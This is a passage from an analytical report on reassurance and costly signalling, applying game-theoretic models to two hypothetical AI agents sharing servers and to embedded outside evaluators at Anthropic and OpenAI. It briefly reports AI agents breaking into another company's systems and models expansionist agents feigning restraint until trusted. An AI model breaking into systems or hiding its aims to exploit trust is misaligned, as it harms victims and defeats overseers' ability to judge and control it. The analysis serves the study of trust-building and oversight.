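Mikhail Gorbachev took a long series of unilateral steps, and the early ones met with little response. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration continued to test. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, which is close to Osgood's advice to persist at about the same level of risk. The moratorium failed on its own terms, since the United States never joined it, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987.

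Gorbachev made a much more substantial announcement at the United Nations in December 1988, when he promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He made the promise publicly, without asking for an equal cut in return, and Western governments could watch the divisions leave. The Soviet Union kept its nuclear forces, the secure base that Osgood's first rule requires. NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe two years later.

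Gorbachev's steps have several competing explanations. One is that the Soviet economy was struggling to support its military spending. Some writers credit the American arms build-up of the 1980s with forcing the Soviet Union to retreat, while others emphasise a change of ideas among the Soviet leadership. In the first two explanations, Gorbachev had little choice, and Western concessions or trust had little influence on his decisions.

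These explanations also affect how much a Western observer should have learned from the cuts. If economic weakness would have forced an expansionist Soviet Union to make the same cuts, they were weak evidence of its intentions. The total of 500,000 troops is open to this objection. The choice of tank divisions is less open to it, because a poor but expansionist government could have saved money by cutting units deep inside the Soviet Union and keeping the ones it would need to attack Western Europe. Similarly, if B reduces its scanning, A should ask whether B's firm was cutting its computing budget anyway, and whether B gave up the scans that an intruder would have kept.

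Bidgood's second example of GRIT, after Kennedy, is President George H. W. Bush, who announced in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw most of its shorter-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar measures about a week later. This is probably the closest match to Osgood's procedure in the Cold War, because large unilateral steps drew a quick reply without a treaty. But it came weeks after a failed coup in Moscow made both governments worry about who controlled Soviet weapons, so each had its own reason to want them in fewer places, whatever the other did.

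### Gestures that nobody answered

In 1979 the Soviet Union conspicuously reduced its troops in East Germany, a gesture that Kriesberg says failed because other factors overwhelmed it. NATO was then preparing to decide on new missiles in Europe, partly because the Soviet Union was deploying SS-20 missiles. It approved them in December, and Soviet troops entered Afghanistan later that month. Western governments had reason to see the troop cut as an attempt to influence the missile decision.

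The case supports Osgood's view that threats and conciliatory moves destroy each other's credibility, but it also fits the simpler explanation that NATO had already made its decision. GRIT has ten rules, so its defenders can usually explain a failure by pointing to one that the initiator broke. This makes the theory hard to test on historical cases unless someone judges how closely an initiative followed the rules before knowing how it turned out.

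President Anwar Sadat of Egypt made two attempts at conciliation with Israel that are useful to compare. In February 1971 he offered to start work on reopening the Suez Canal if Israel partially withdrew from Sinai. Because the offer was conditional, Israel had nothing to observe until it moved first, and no agreement followed. In November 1977 he flew to Jerusalem. Kriesberg emphasises that the visit was public and irrevocable, and that it changed Israeli opinion enough to make the peace treaty of March 1979 possible.

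Sadat's visit contradicts Osgood's advice to begin with small steps. Circumstances had also changed by 1977. Sadat had concluded that American support was the key to getting what he wanted from Israel, and he hoped to avoid a Geneva conference that would give the Soviet Union and the most hostile Arab governments a say. Israel also had new leaders who were strong enough at home to make concessions.

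Kriesberg's examples can be arranged by whether a leader made a large public gesture and whether the two sides then reached an accommodation.

| | Accommodation | No accommodation |
|---|---|---|
| Large public gesture | Test ban, 1963; Sadat in Jerusalem, 1977 | Soviet troop cuts in East Germany, 1979 |
| No such gesture | Austrian State Treaty, 1955; US–Soviet détente, early 1970s | Rapacki Plan for a nuclear-free Central Europe; US approach on missile talks, 1967; Sadat's offer, 1971 |

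An accommodation followed two of the three attempts that included a gesture and two of the five that did not. The difference is in the direction GRIT predicts, but eight cases are too few to establish it, and Kriesberg did not choose them at random. Famous successes are also easier to remember than small gestures that everyone ignored. Kriesberg observes that in Egyptian–Israeli and US–Soviet relations, failed attempts at de-escalation are easier to find than successful ones.

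### Anthropic, OpenAI and outside evaluators

An exchange in 2026 between two AI developers resembles the start of a GRIT sequence, although the parties were human-run companies, not AI agents. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes and criticises this passage. On 12 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

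Anthropic started to carry out its pledge about a month later, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic said that it could not veto METR's findings on risks, though it could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could dispute in public.

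METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it. Gyges had already argued in September that METR has close social ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

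OpenAI responded on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. The terms were narrower than Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". The assignment in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* was six weeks long. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's.

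Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to staff who were not on the approved list, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

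OpenAI may also not have been responding to Anthropic at all. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during the summer. Both developers then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the pilot to the accord, and that California had sued the company over its safety record that same week. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. As with Kennedy and Khrushchev, two parties under the same pressure can make similar concessions without either influencing the other.

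The pledges also differed from Osgood's steps in that an initiator in GRIT wants to reassure its opponent, while Anthropic and OpenAI were trying at least as much to reassure the public and governments. OpenAI may have learned little about whether Anthropic would slow down if OpenAI did. But the evaluators improved the exchange in a way that A and B could copy. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. Everyone could therefore see roughly how large each company's step was and where it fell short.

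OpenAI's reply also shows that there are responses other than silence and betrayal. B might answer A's step with a much smaller one, and A would then need to decide whether to continue. In the earlier example, A gained twice the size of its step if B fully reciprocated and lost the size of the step if B ignored it, so B's full response was worth three times the step to A. If a partial response is worth proportionally less, A breaks even when B gives back one third as much as A gave. Above that level, A can repeat a step of the same size without losing, but it has no reason to take a bigger one until B's responses grow.

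## How large a concession must be to tell the types apart

Osgood advised initiators to begin with small steps but did not say how small. An expansionist B can easily match a tiny step from A, and a security-seeking B that doubts A's intentions will not risk matching a huge one. Kydd's 2000 model, which he developed in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, identifies the steps in between that only a security-seeking player would take. He had states in mind, but the model applies to any two players with the same payoffs.

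### Kydd's two-round model

Two players play the first section's game twice, with all payoffs in the early round multiplied by α. This number represents the stakes of the early round relative to the later, more important one. When α is 0.2, mutual cooperation in the early round earns a security-seeking agent 0.4 instead of 2. Between the rounds, each player sees the other's move and revises its trust. For A and B, the early round could be a week in which both leave one shared server alone, and the later round a decision about all the shared servers.

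Suppose that security-seeking agents cooperate in the early round, expansionist agents defect, and both players expect this. A security-seeking agent that sees cooperation then knows the other agent is also security-seeking, so it cooperates in the later round. If it sees defection, it defects. This pattern is stable only if neither type would gain by departing from it. The two bounds below were derived for this report from the payoff table and are not Kydd's formulas. They assume that both players start with the same trust, t.

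Consider an expansionist B that thinks of mimicry. Cooperating in the early round costs it α whatever A does, since it earns 1 instead of 2 if A cooperates and −1 instead of 0 if A defects, each multiplied by α. In return, a security-seeking A will trust B in the later round, where B can defect and earn 2 instead of 0. B expects A to be security-seeking with probability t, so the deception is worth 2t on average. Mimicry does not pay when

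α ≥ 2t.

A security-seeking B can look forward to the same later gain, because mutual cooperation also earns it 2 instead of 0. But it pays less to get there. If A is security-seeking, B does better by cooperating in the early round (2 instead of 1), and if A is expansionist, B does worse (−1 instead of 0). The average cost is α(1 − t) − αt, or α(1 − 2t). B therefore dares to cooperate when α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t, which for t below 1/2 means

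α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

If t is 1/2 or more, early cooperation costs a security-seeking agent nothing on average and there is no upper limit.

A step distinguishes the types when α lies between the two bounds. This window has width 4t² / (1 − 2t), which is positive for every t above zero, so a suitable step always exists. But the width shrinks with the square of trust. The last column of the table shows how far A could miss the middle of the window in either direction and still be inside it.

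| Trust (t) | Smallest α that deters mimicry | Largest α a security-seeking agent will risk | Permissible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 67% |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 | 1% |

The window narrows because the types become harder to tell apart as trust (t) falls. An expansionist agent always loses α by cooperating early, while a security-seeking one loses α(1 − 2t). At t = 1/3 the security-seeking agent loses only a third as much as the expansionist. At t = 0.01 it loses 98 per cent as much, because it too expects the other agent to exploit it.

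### Outside the window

The bounds agree with the model's predictions that Yoder and Haynes list for 18 combinations of trust and stakes. At t = 1/3, they predict separation when α is 0.8 or 1, but not when it is 0.6 or below. They also don't predict it at α = 2, where a security-seeking agent becomes indifferent. At t = 1/2, separation begins at α = 1. At t = 2/3, it occurs only at α = 2, the only listed value above the lower bound of 1.33.

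When α is too large for the level of trust, nobody cooperates in either round, which is what offensive realists expect in general. When α is too small and trust is below 1/2, security-seeking agents cooperate early and expansionist ones sometimes do. The expansionist agents cannot all cooperate early, because cooperation would then leave trust at its starting level, too low for later cooperation, and they would gain nothing from their concession. B's cooperation therefore raises A's trust without making A certain of B's type, so A cooperates in the later round only some of the time.

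When trust is above 1/2 and the early stakes are low, both types cooperate early. A security-seeking agent then cooperates in the later round despite having learned nothing about its partner's type, and an expansionist partner exploits it.

This makes Osgood's procedure look less informative. In the earlier example A's steps were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so the opening step was an eighth of the final one. If those two steps were the only rounds, α would be 0.125, and the types would separate only if trust lay between about 0.056 and 0.0625. With trust at 0.2, an expansionist B would give up 0.125 for a later gain worth 0.4. B's answer to A's opening step is therefore a reason for A to take the next step, but poor evidence of how B will answer the last one.

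### The Goldilocks objection

Offensive realists doubt that the suitable range exists in practice. Rosato's *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) argued that states' intentions cannot be reliably judged from their domestic characteristics or their behaviour. Yoder and Haynes describe the more specific complaint as a "Goldilocks problem". When states are insecure or distrustful, a cooperative signal is too risky even for a peaceful state, so none would be sent. When exploitation is difficult or unlikely, hostile states also cooperate, hiding their aims until a better opportunity comes, so cooperation would not distinguish them from peaceful states.

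Kydd's answer rests on the difference between the types in the payoff table. Restraint costs only the expansionist type a gain from exploitation, so the peaceful type is always somewhat more willing to cooperate, and some stakes must attract it and put off the other. Yoder and Haynes quote his conclusion that peaceful states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Kydd was also among the scholars who replied to Rosato in the journal *International Security*, in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*

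Kydd is right that the window exists, except at t = 0. Both bounds are then zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero whatever the evidence. No concession can therefore reassure an agent whose designers have told it to treat every rival as certainly hostile. Yoder and Haynes object that uncertainty about intentions does not justify such an assumption, because a rational player that is uncertain has to take account of informative signals.

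But the objection still largely holds if it is about precision. An agent with trust of 0.01 would have to size its concession to within about 1 per cent. In a network, A's ordinary scanning might vary by more than that from day to day, so B could not tell a deliberate concession from a normal drop in scanning.

### What the step costs an honest sender

The window also depends on how much a cooperating agent loses if the other defects, which was α in the calculation so far. If both agents keep backups and monitoring in reserve, and this halves the loss in the early round, the window at t = 0.1 runs from 0.36 to 0.57, about four times as wide as before. If the reserve cuts the loss to a tenth, a security-seeking agent loses nothing on average by cooperating early, so the upper limit disappears.

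A strong reserve lets A take bigger steps safely, but A learns less from small ones. This is because the reserve also protects an expansionist agent, which then loses less by mimicry. The smallest informative step therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.36 and then to 1.05. In the last case, the early concession would have to be slightly larger than the interaction A was trying to prepare for.

A concession hurts an honest agent more when the agent also faces other threats. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that models of reassurance have understated how much a peaceful sender loses by signaling. A state that cuts its forces is weaker against everybody, not only the rival it wants to reassure. Coercive threats are easier to make credible, he says, because a leader who publicly promises to stand firm is punished only for backing down, so an honest leader loses nothing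 by promising. Promises of restraint seldom work this way, because domestic audiences rarely punish a leader for abandoning a concession to a rival.

A has the same difficulty if it scans less and so misses intruders who have nothing to do with B. Suppose this exposure lowers either type's payoff by an extra 0.5α. At t = 0.1 the window moves down to between 0.13 and 0.15 and narrows to less than half its width. It never closes entirely, because the extra loss is the same for both types, but A has even less room for error. A could recover some of that room by choosing steps that affect only B, such as leaving alone a server that no other attacker is likely to use. Yoder concludes only that reassurance is usually harder than showing resolve, not that it is impossible.

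### Testing the model on people

Researchers had hardly tested the model, apart from a case study by Kydd himself, before Yoder and Haynes ran a laboratory experiment on it at Purdue University. They collected 8,046 observations from 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates. In each game the computer paired two subjects at random, gave each a type, and told them the probability that the other was security-seeking, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. It also set α at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Payoffs in the later round were $1, $0.67, $0.33 or nothing, which are the payoffs in the earlier table on a different scale.

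After the early round, subjects saw their partner's move and guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right. They also stated how confident they were. The researchers could therefore measure separately whether a cooperative move was good evidence of a peaceful type and whether the subjects who saw it took it as such.

Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation. Under the model, security-seeking players should have cooperated early in 17 of the 18 combinations, and in 14, pairs of security-seeking players should always have cooperated later.

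The signals worked in the direction Kydd expected. Security-seeking players made under 60 per cent of the cooperative moves at α = 0.2 and nearly 85 per cent at α = 2. Expansionist players quickly stopped cooperating as the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while security-seeking players cooperated at about the same rate up to 0.6 and then cooperated less. Subjects' trust also rose more after a cooperative move when the stakes were higher. As a result, peaceful pairs cooperated most often in the later round at intermediate stakes.

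But peaceful pairs did not cooperate very often. Averaged over the three levels of trust, their highest cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent, at α = 0.6. At high trust, their highest rate was 54 per cent, at α = 1, where the model predicts 100 per cent. At low trust, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1.

The results therefore count against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust need not matter, although Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that in his model, too, the window of workable concession sizes narrows as trust falls. The lowest level of trust they tested was 1/3, where the window is still wide, so the experiment did not reach the levels at which choosing the right size becomes really difficult.

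By a rough calculation, the observed signals would not persuade a suspicious receiver, with initial trust of 0.1, to cooperate. If half of all players were security-seeking, a figure of 85 per cent means that security-seeking players were nearly six times as likely as expansionist players to cooperate at α = 2. Evidence of that strength would raise trust from 1/3 to about 0.74, but from 0.1 to only about 0.39, short of the 1/2 that cooperation requires. A figure of 60 per cent would raise trust from 0.1 to just 0.14.

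### Receivers who discount credible signals

Part of the shortfall came from the people who read the signals. When cooperating early was the better choice for security-seeking players, 43.4 per cent of them defected. With high trust and α at 0.6, cooperating early was worth $0.91 on average, given how the other subjects played, compared with $0.65 for defecting.

Players who defected also learned less from the evidence. Their trust rose by 0.189 on average after they saw a partner cooperate, compared with 0.254 for players who had cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of rational states but may describe how some people behave, since worst-case thinking seems to be a trait that only some people have.

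Subjects reported their beliefs after making the early choice, so some may have become pessimistic to justify defecting, rather than defecting because they were pessimistic. The subjects were also students. Yoder and Haynes think experienced policymakers might come closer to the model, though they found no sign that subjects changed their play with practice.

Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun used survey experiments on the American public to study how people respond to costly signals. They found that the people most likely to update after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal pushed opinions further apart. A larger concession may therefore fail to persuade the most suspicious receivers, whom a sender most needs to persuade.

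With this kind of discounting, a window is no longer guaranteed to exist. Suppose that only 80 per cent of security-seeking partners respond to early cooperation by cooperating later, and the rest remain suspicious and defect. A mimic's later gain falls from 2t to 1.6t, because some of the partners it meant to exploit defect. The honest agent's gain falls further, to 1.4t, because it sometimes cooperates with a partner who defects. When t is below 0.0625, the smallest concession that deters a mimic is then larger than the largest an honest agent will make, so no concession separates the types. If only 60 per cent respond, the same thing happens whenever t is below 1/6.

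An automated receiver need not share these habits. If its designers give it an explicit estimate of trust and a rule for revising it, it can respond to a cooperative move exactly as the evidence warrants. But they could just as easily build in the same pessimism, for instance by capping how far trust may rise in a day, and a cap that keeps trust below 1/2 affects the sender just as a suspicious person would. A would benefit from learning how B updates before conceding much.

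### What A would need to know

To choose α, A must value both the step and the later interaction. Suppose A's firm estimates that one payoff unit in the later round, where the agents decide about all the shared servers, is worth $1 million. At trust of 0.1, the corresponding unit in the early round should be worth between $200,000 and $250,000, and A picks $225,000. But firms rarely know the cost of a network intrusion to within 30 per cent. If the later unit is really worth $1.3 million, α is only 0.17, and an expansionist agent would gladly make the same concession. If it is worth $700,000, α is 0.32, and A has taken more risk than the prospect of peace justifies.

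A also needs to estimate its trust in B, and B needs to know that estimate. The bounds on A's step depend on it, because an expansionist A gains from deceiving B only if B is the kind of agent that will cooperate. If A's trust was 0.1, B can take a step of 0.22 as proof of peaceful intent. If A's trust was 0.15, the same step proves little, because the lower bound would have been 0.30.

A could announce its estimate, but that would be cheap talk, because an expansionist A would understate its trust to make a small step look like a large sacrifice. B does better to rely on evidence both agents can see, such as how often agents of B's kind have turned out to be intruders.

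If two agents trust each other to different degrees, the same size of step may suit neither. Yoder and Haynes report that Kydd found his main results unchanged when the players start with unequal trust. With these payoffs, however, an agent whose trust is 0.1 needs stakes between 0.20 and 0.25, while one whose trust is 0.2 needs stakes between 0.40 and 0.67, so the more trusting agent has to concede more. A simple reciprocity rule that required equal steps could make one agent's step too small to tell the types apart or the other's too risky to take.

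The subject of each step also matters. Kydd's example had states cooperating on a trade treaty and then a security treaty, which assumes that a state's type is the same on both. Yoder objects that a state may be compatible with its rival on some issues but not others, and that an incompatible state has reason to obscure which issue explains its behaviour. Similarly, B might have no interest in a supplier's web server but a strong interest in A's customer database.

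If A's trust is 0.1 and a perfectly informative step shows that B is peaceful about the web server, A should cooperate on the database only if it thinks there is at least a 44 per cent chance that the finding carries over. This assumes that A's trust about the database otherwise stays at 0.1. The early step should therefore concern the same kind of access as the later one, on a smaller scale.

A can only guess many of these quantities, so the easiest improvement may be to raise its trust in B before making any concession. Raising that trust from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the window more than five times as wide. Records from a hosting company that has watched B for a year might do this at no risk to A, unless B behaved well all year because it expected someone to check.

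## How expansionist agents imitate restraint, and which costs stop them

An expansionist B can behave well for a year in the hope that A will come to trust it with something more valuable. In the meantime, B gives up what it could have gained each week by probing A's servers. This mimicry is worthwhile for B as long as the eventual gain from betraying A, discounted for the wait, is larger than the gains B gives up.

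### Patience and rising power

Suppose B would gain 0.1 a week by probing, and that after ten quiet weeks A would give it access to a database worth 2 to an intruder. If B values a gain next week 1 per cent less than the same gain this week, ten weeks of probing are worth about 0.96 to it now and the later access is worth 1.81, so it waits. If it discounts by 20 per cent a week, the probing is worth 0.45 and the access 0.21, so it starts probing at once.

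Ten quiet weeks are therefore good evidence about an agent's goals only if the agent is impatient. Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, modelled a receiver that is unsure of both the sender's goals and its time horizon, and found that not knowing how patient the sender is makes its goals harder to judge. An agent that its firm will soon replace can still have reason to wait if the firm is patient, because the replacement can collect the prize.

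An agent that expects to become more powerful has more reason to wait, because the prize will be worth more to it. If B's firm is about to give B a more capable model, and the database will then be worth 6 to B instead of 2, even the B that discounts by 20 per cent waits, because the prize is now worth 0.64 to it.

Yoder gives two reasons why a rising state's cooperation is poor evidence of its intentions. Stronger states can punish it while it is weak, so it may cooperate whatever its intentions, and that pressure eases as it grows. A state with hostile aims also has reason to hide them early, since a worried rival could act to stop its rise. His example is American observers in the early 2000s, who had seen little in China's conduct that challenged the existing order, though some pointed out that even a hostile China would have cooperated while its economy was growing.

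Yoder notes that in models of reassurance the greediest states reveal themselves, because they would rather pursue their aims at once than avoid opposition. If B could gain 1 a week by probing, it would give up about 9.6 by holding back for ten weeks to win a prize worth 1.8, even at a discount of 1 per cent a week. The agents most likely to deceive A are therefore those with little to gain now and much to gain later.

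A larger prize for betrayal in the later round can also close the separation window, the range of concessions that only a security-seeking agent would make. The earlier calculation assumed that this prize was worth 2 to an expansionist agent. If it is worth g times as much, the smallest concession that deters mimicry rises from 2t to 2tg, while the largest that a security-seeking agent will risk stays the same. The window disappears when g reaches 1 / (1 − 2t). The prize has to triple to close the window when trust is 1/3, but it only has to grow by 25 per cent when trust is 0.1.

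### Four kinds of cost

A concession is only one of the costly signals A can send. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it spends something it cannot get back, and ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that these differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on its later conduct. Combining these differences in other ways gives two more kinds, which he called installment costs and reducible costs.

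| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example for agent A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | A's firm pays for an outside audit of A |
| Installment | Later | No | A's firm commits to paying a monitoring service every month to log A's traffic |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A's firm signs a contract to pay a penalty if A probes the shared servers |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | A's firm leaves a deposit with a third party, which returns it if A stays away from the servers |

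Most real signals mix these kinds of cost. Quek's example is a nuclear base that the United States builds in another country to show that it would defend that country. The construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Installment costs can have a weakness that sunk costs do not, because the sender may stop paying. If A's firm can cancel the monitoring service next month, B should count only one month's fee.

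Quek's examples of reducible costs were mostly signals of resolve, such as bomb shelters for civilians. A government pays for shelters in advance and recovers part of the cost only if there is a war, so building them makes a threat to fight more believable. To reassure, a signal must instead let the sender recover its money by keeping the peace.

A rival learns more from a reducible cost if the sender can recover it only by behaving peacefully. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds of cost to AI and lists investment in more interpretable models as reducible. But a developer could recover much of that investment by understanding its products better, whether or not it behaves peacefully. If so, a rival learns little about its intentions from the investment.

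Quek tested how people judge the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that country X had threatened war over territory and had accepted a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
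| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made the threat more credible at the low level. For the other three kinds, a cost of 2 was no better than a cost of 0, which fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal can look like a lack of resolve. But ratings of the four threats differed greatly even at zero cost, so the wording of the questions must have affected the answers. At the high level, reducible costs and tying hands did almost equally well, and the steeper rise for reducible costs comes largely from their lower starting point. Because the participants were judging threats, the results are only weak evidence of how anyone would judge a promise of restraint.

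### When the prize is very large

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask which of these costs would work if the sender were about to become overwhelmingly powerful. They consider the possibility of the United States developing AI that could threaten other countries' survival. A frightened rival might attack before that happens, so the United States would want to show that it would not use such an advantage. Patell and Guest stress that an advantage this large may not be technically possible, but a rival could fear it anyway.

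They call the main difficulty the power shift problem. A signal has to be informative about what the sender will do once it is powerful and faces fewer constraints. A penalty that looks large today may also be trivial once the sender is much richer.

The simple model in their appendix can be applied to A with invented numbers. Suppose A's firm plans to replace A with a far more capable version, which could break into B's network and do as it liked there. B can act first by getting the hosting company to expel A from the shared servers, in which case each side would lose 1. If B does nothing, an expansionist A would gain 20 from a break-in and a security-seeking A would gain nothing, while B's firm would lose 20. B does not know which type A is.

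Suppose A's firm tries to reassure B by paying for an audit, a sunk cost. A security-seeking A would pay up to 1 to avoid expulsion, but an expansionist A would pay up to 21, because avoiding expulsion also preserves its chance to carry out a break-in worth 20. An expansionist A will therefore match any fee that a security-seeking A would pay, and B learns nothing from the payment. The same is true of the monthly monitoring fee, which A's firm pays whether or not A breaks in.

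This result seems to conflict with Kydd's, in which some concession always separates the types. The results differ because an expansionist agent in Kydd's model loses more by conceding, since it gives up a chance to exploit the other. Both types pay the same audit fee, and the expansionist type has more to gain by paying it. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026) used a different model, of groups whose members meet over many generations. They found a role for costly reassurance at an intermediate range of costs, although the same messages could prolong a stalemate once violence had begun.

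Tying hands can protect B without revealing A's type. Suppose A's firm signs a contract to pay a penalty if A breaks in. An expansionist A will sign too, because it can at least refrain and get 0, which is better than losing 1 through expulsion. But if the penalty is at least 20, an expansionist A has no reason to break in after signing, so B is safe with either type. If the penalty is 15, an expansionist A still breaks in and keeps 5.

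Patell and Guest find the same threshold for reducible costs, so a deposit that A's firm loses after a break-in has to be worth at least 20. Both kinds of cost reassure B by changing what A will want to do later, so A's present intentions matter less.

Tying hands and deposits do reveal A's type in one case. An expansionist A might dread leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects B to catch up and break into A's network. If it dreads this more than expulsion, and the penalty is at least 21, it would rather accept expulsion now than sign, so its refusal reveals its type. Patell and Guest show that sunk and installment costs do not reveal the type even in this case.

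These results assume that everyone knows A will gain the power to break in. If B is certain of this, its expected loss from doing nothing is 20 × (1 − t), so it will leave A alone only if t, its trust in A, is at least 0.95. If B thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the new version will be able to break in, trust of 0.5 is enough. Patell and Guest make the same general point about states, noting that rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States will get one. When a rival has such doubts, a signal that falls well short of proof could be enough to prevent an attack.

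### Deposits as large as the prize

States usually tie their hands by making public promises, but Patell and Guest doubt that the penalty for breaking them would be large enough. Voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and a state with overwhelming power might not care how other governments respond.

A deposit avoids both problems because it does not depend on anyone's anger. Patell and Guest consider it among the more promising costly signals, although they treat the idea as speculative and far outside normal national security policy, and they identify three practical difficulties with it.

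The sender may wait until it gets the deposit back and then attack. One proposed way to prevent this is to deposit something the sender can keep using while it is on deposit. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. Similarly, A's firm could run some of its important systems on the hosting company's machines and give the company permission to shut them down after a break-in.

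The deposit must also be large enough, which is difficult if the prize keeps growing. Patell and Guest mention increasing the deposit as the sender gets richer, or using things that powerful AI would not make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. A powerful sender might also steal the deposit back. If the holder can destroy the deposit as soon as it notices an attack, the sender has to strike the victim and the holder at the same time, which is harder.

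A's problem is in some ways easier than that of the United States, because A's firm will still answer to courts and customers after the upgrade and B's network is worth a limited amount. But intrusions are harder to attribute than invasions, so the deposit must be larger. If the third party would trace a break-in to A only a quarter of the time, the deposit must be at least 80 to deter a theft worth 20.

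A large deposit can also deter an honest sender, because the third party might confiscate it by mistake. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the third party wrongly blames a security-seeking A for somebody else's intrusion. With a deposit of 80, A's expected loss is 1.6, more than the 1 it would lose by accepting expulsion. A would therefore refuse to make the deposit, although it has no intention of breaking in. Better detection would reduce both the deposit needed and the chance of losing it unfairly.

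Patell and Guest also describe automatic degradation, in which evidence of an attack triggers the loss without anyone deciding to impose it. Their example is a switch that cuts power to important American military data centres if the United States strikes first. They compare its structure to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint by any participant would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them. For A, the hosting company could install software that revokes A's access as soon as the software logs an intrusion from A's addresses. This removes the delay but also gives an expansionist B a reason to forge an intrusion.

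All these penalties require a target that has something to lose, which is a further problem for software that its owner can copy. Penalties would matter less if A could make a break-in impossible, an arrangement Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee.

### Reciprocity makes good behaviour common and uninformative

A could also influence B by cooperating when B cooperates and retaliating when B does not. Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, argue that a state which does this reliably gives hostile states a strong reason to behave well, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence of their intentions. A state that reciprocates less learns more from cooperation but gets less of it from hostile states. Haynes and Yoder illustrate the trade-off with British foreign policy before the First World War.

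With the payoffs from the first section, the threat of permanent retaliation deters an expansionist B whenever the chance of another round is above one-half. If that chance is 0.6, for example, B can expect 2.5 in total by cooperating and only 2 by exploiting A. It therefore cooperates, as a security-seeking B would, and A cannot tell the two types apart.

Now suppose that A overlooks half of all breaches. An expansionist B can expect about 2.9 by exploiting A in every round until A responds, so it starts immediately and reveals its type. Against an expansionist B, A would earn 5 in total by reciprocating reliably, but about −1.4 by overlooking half the breaches. If A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is expansionist, it gives up about 2.6 on average to learn B's type. That is worthwhile only if A will soon have to make a larger decision that depends on B's type.

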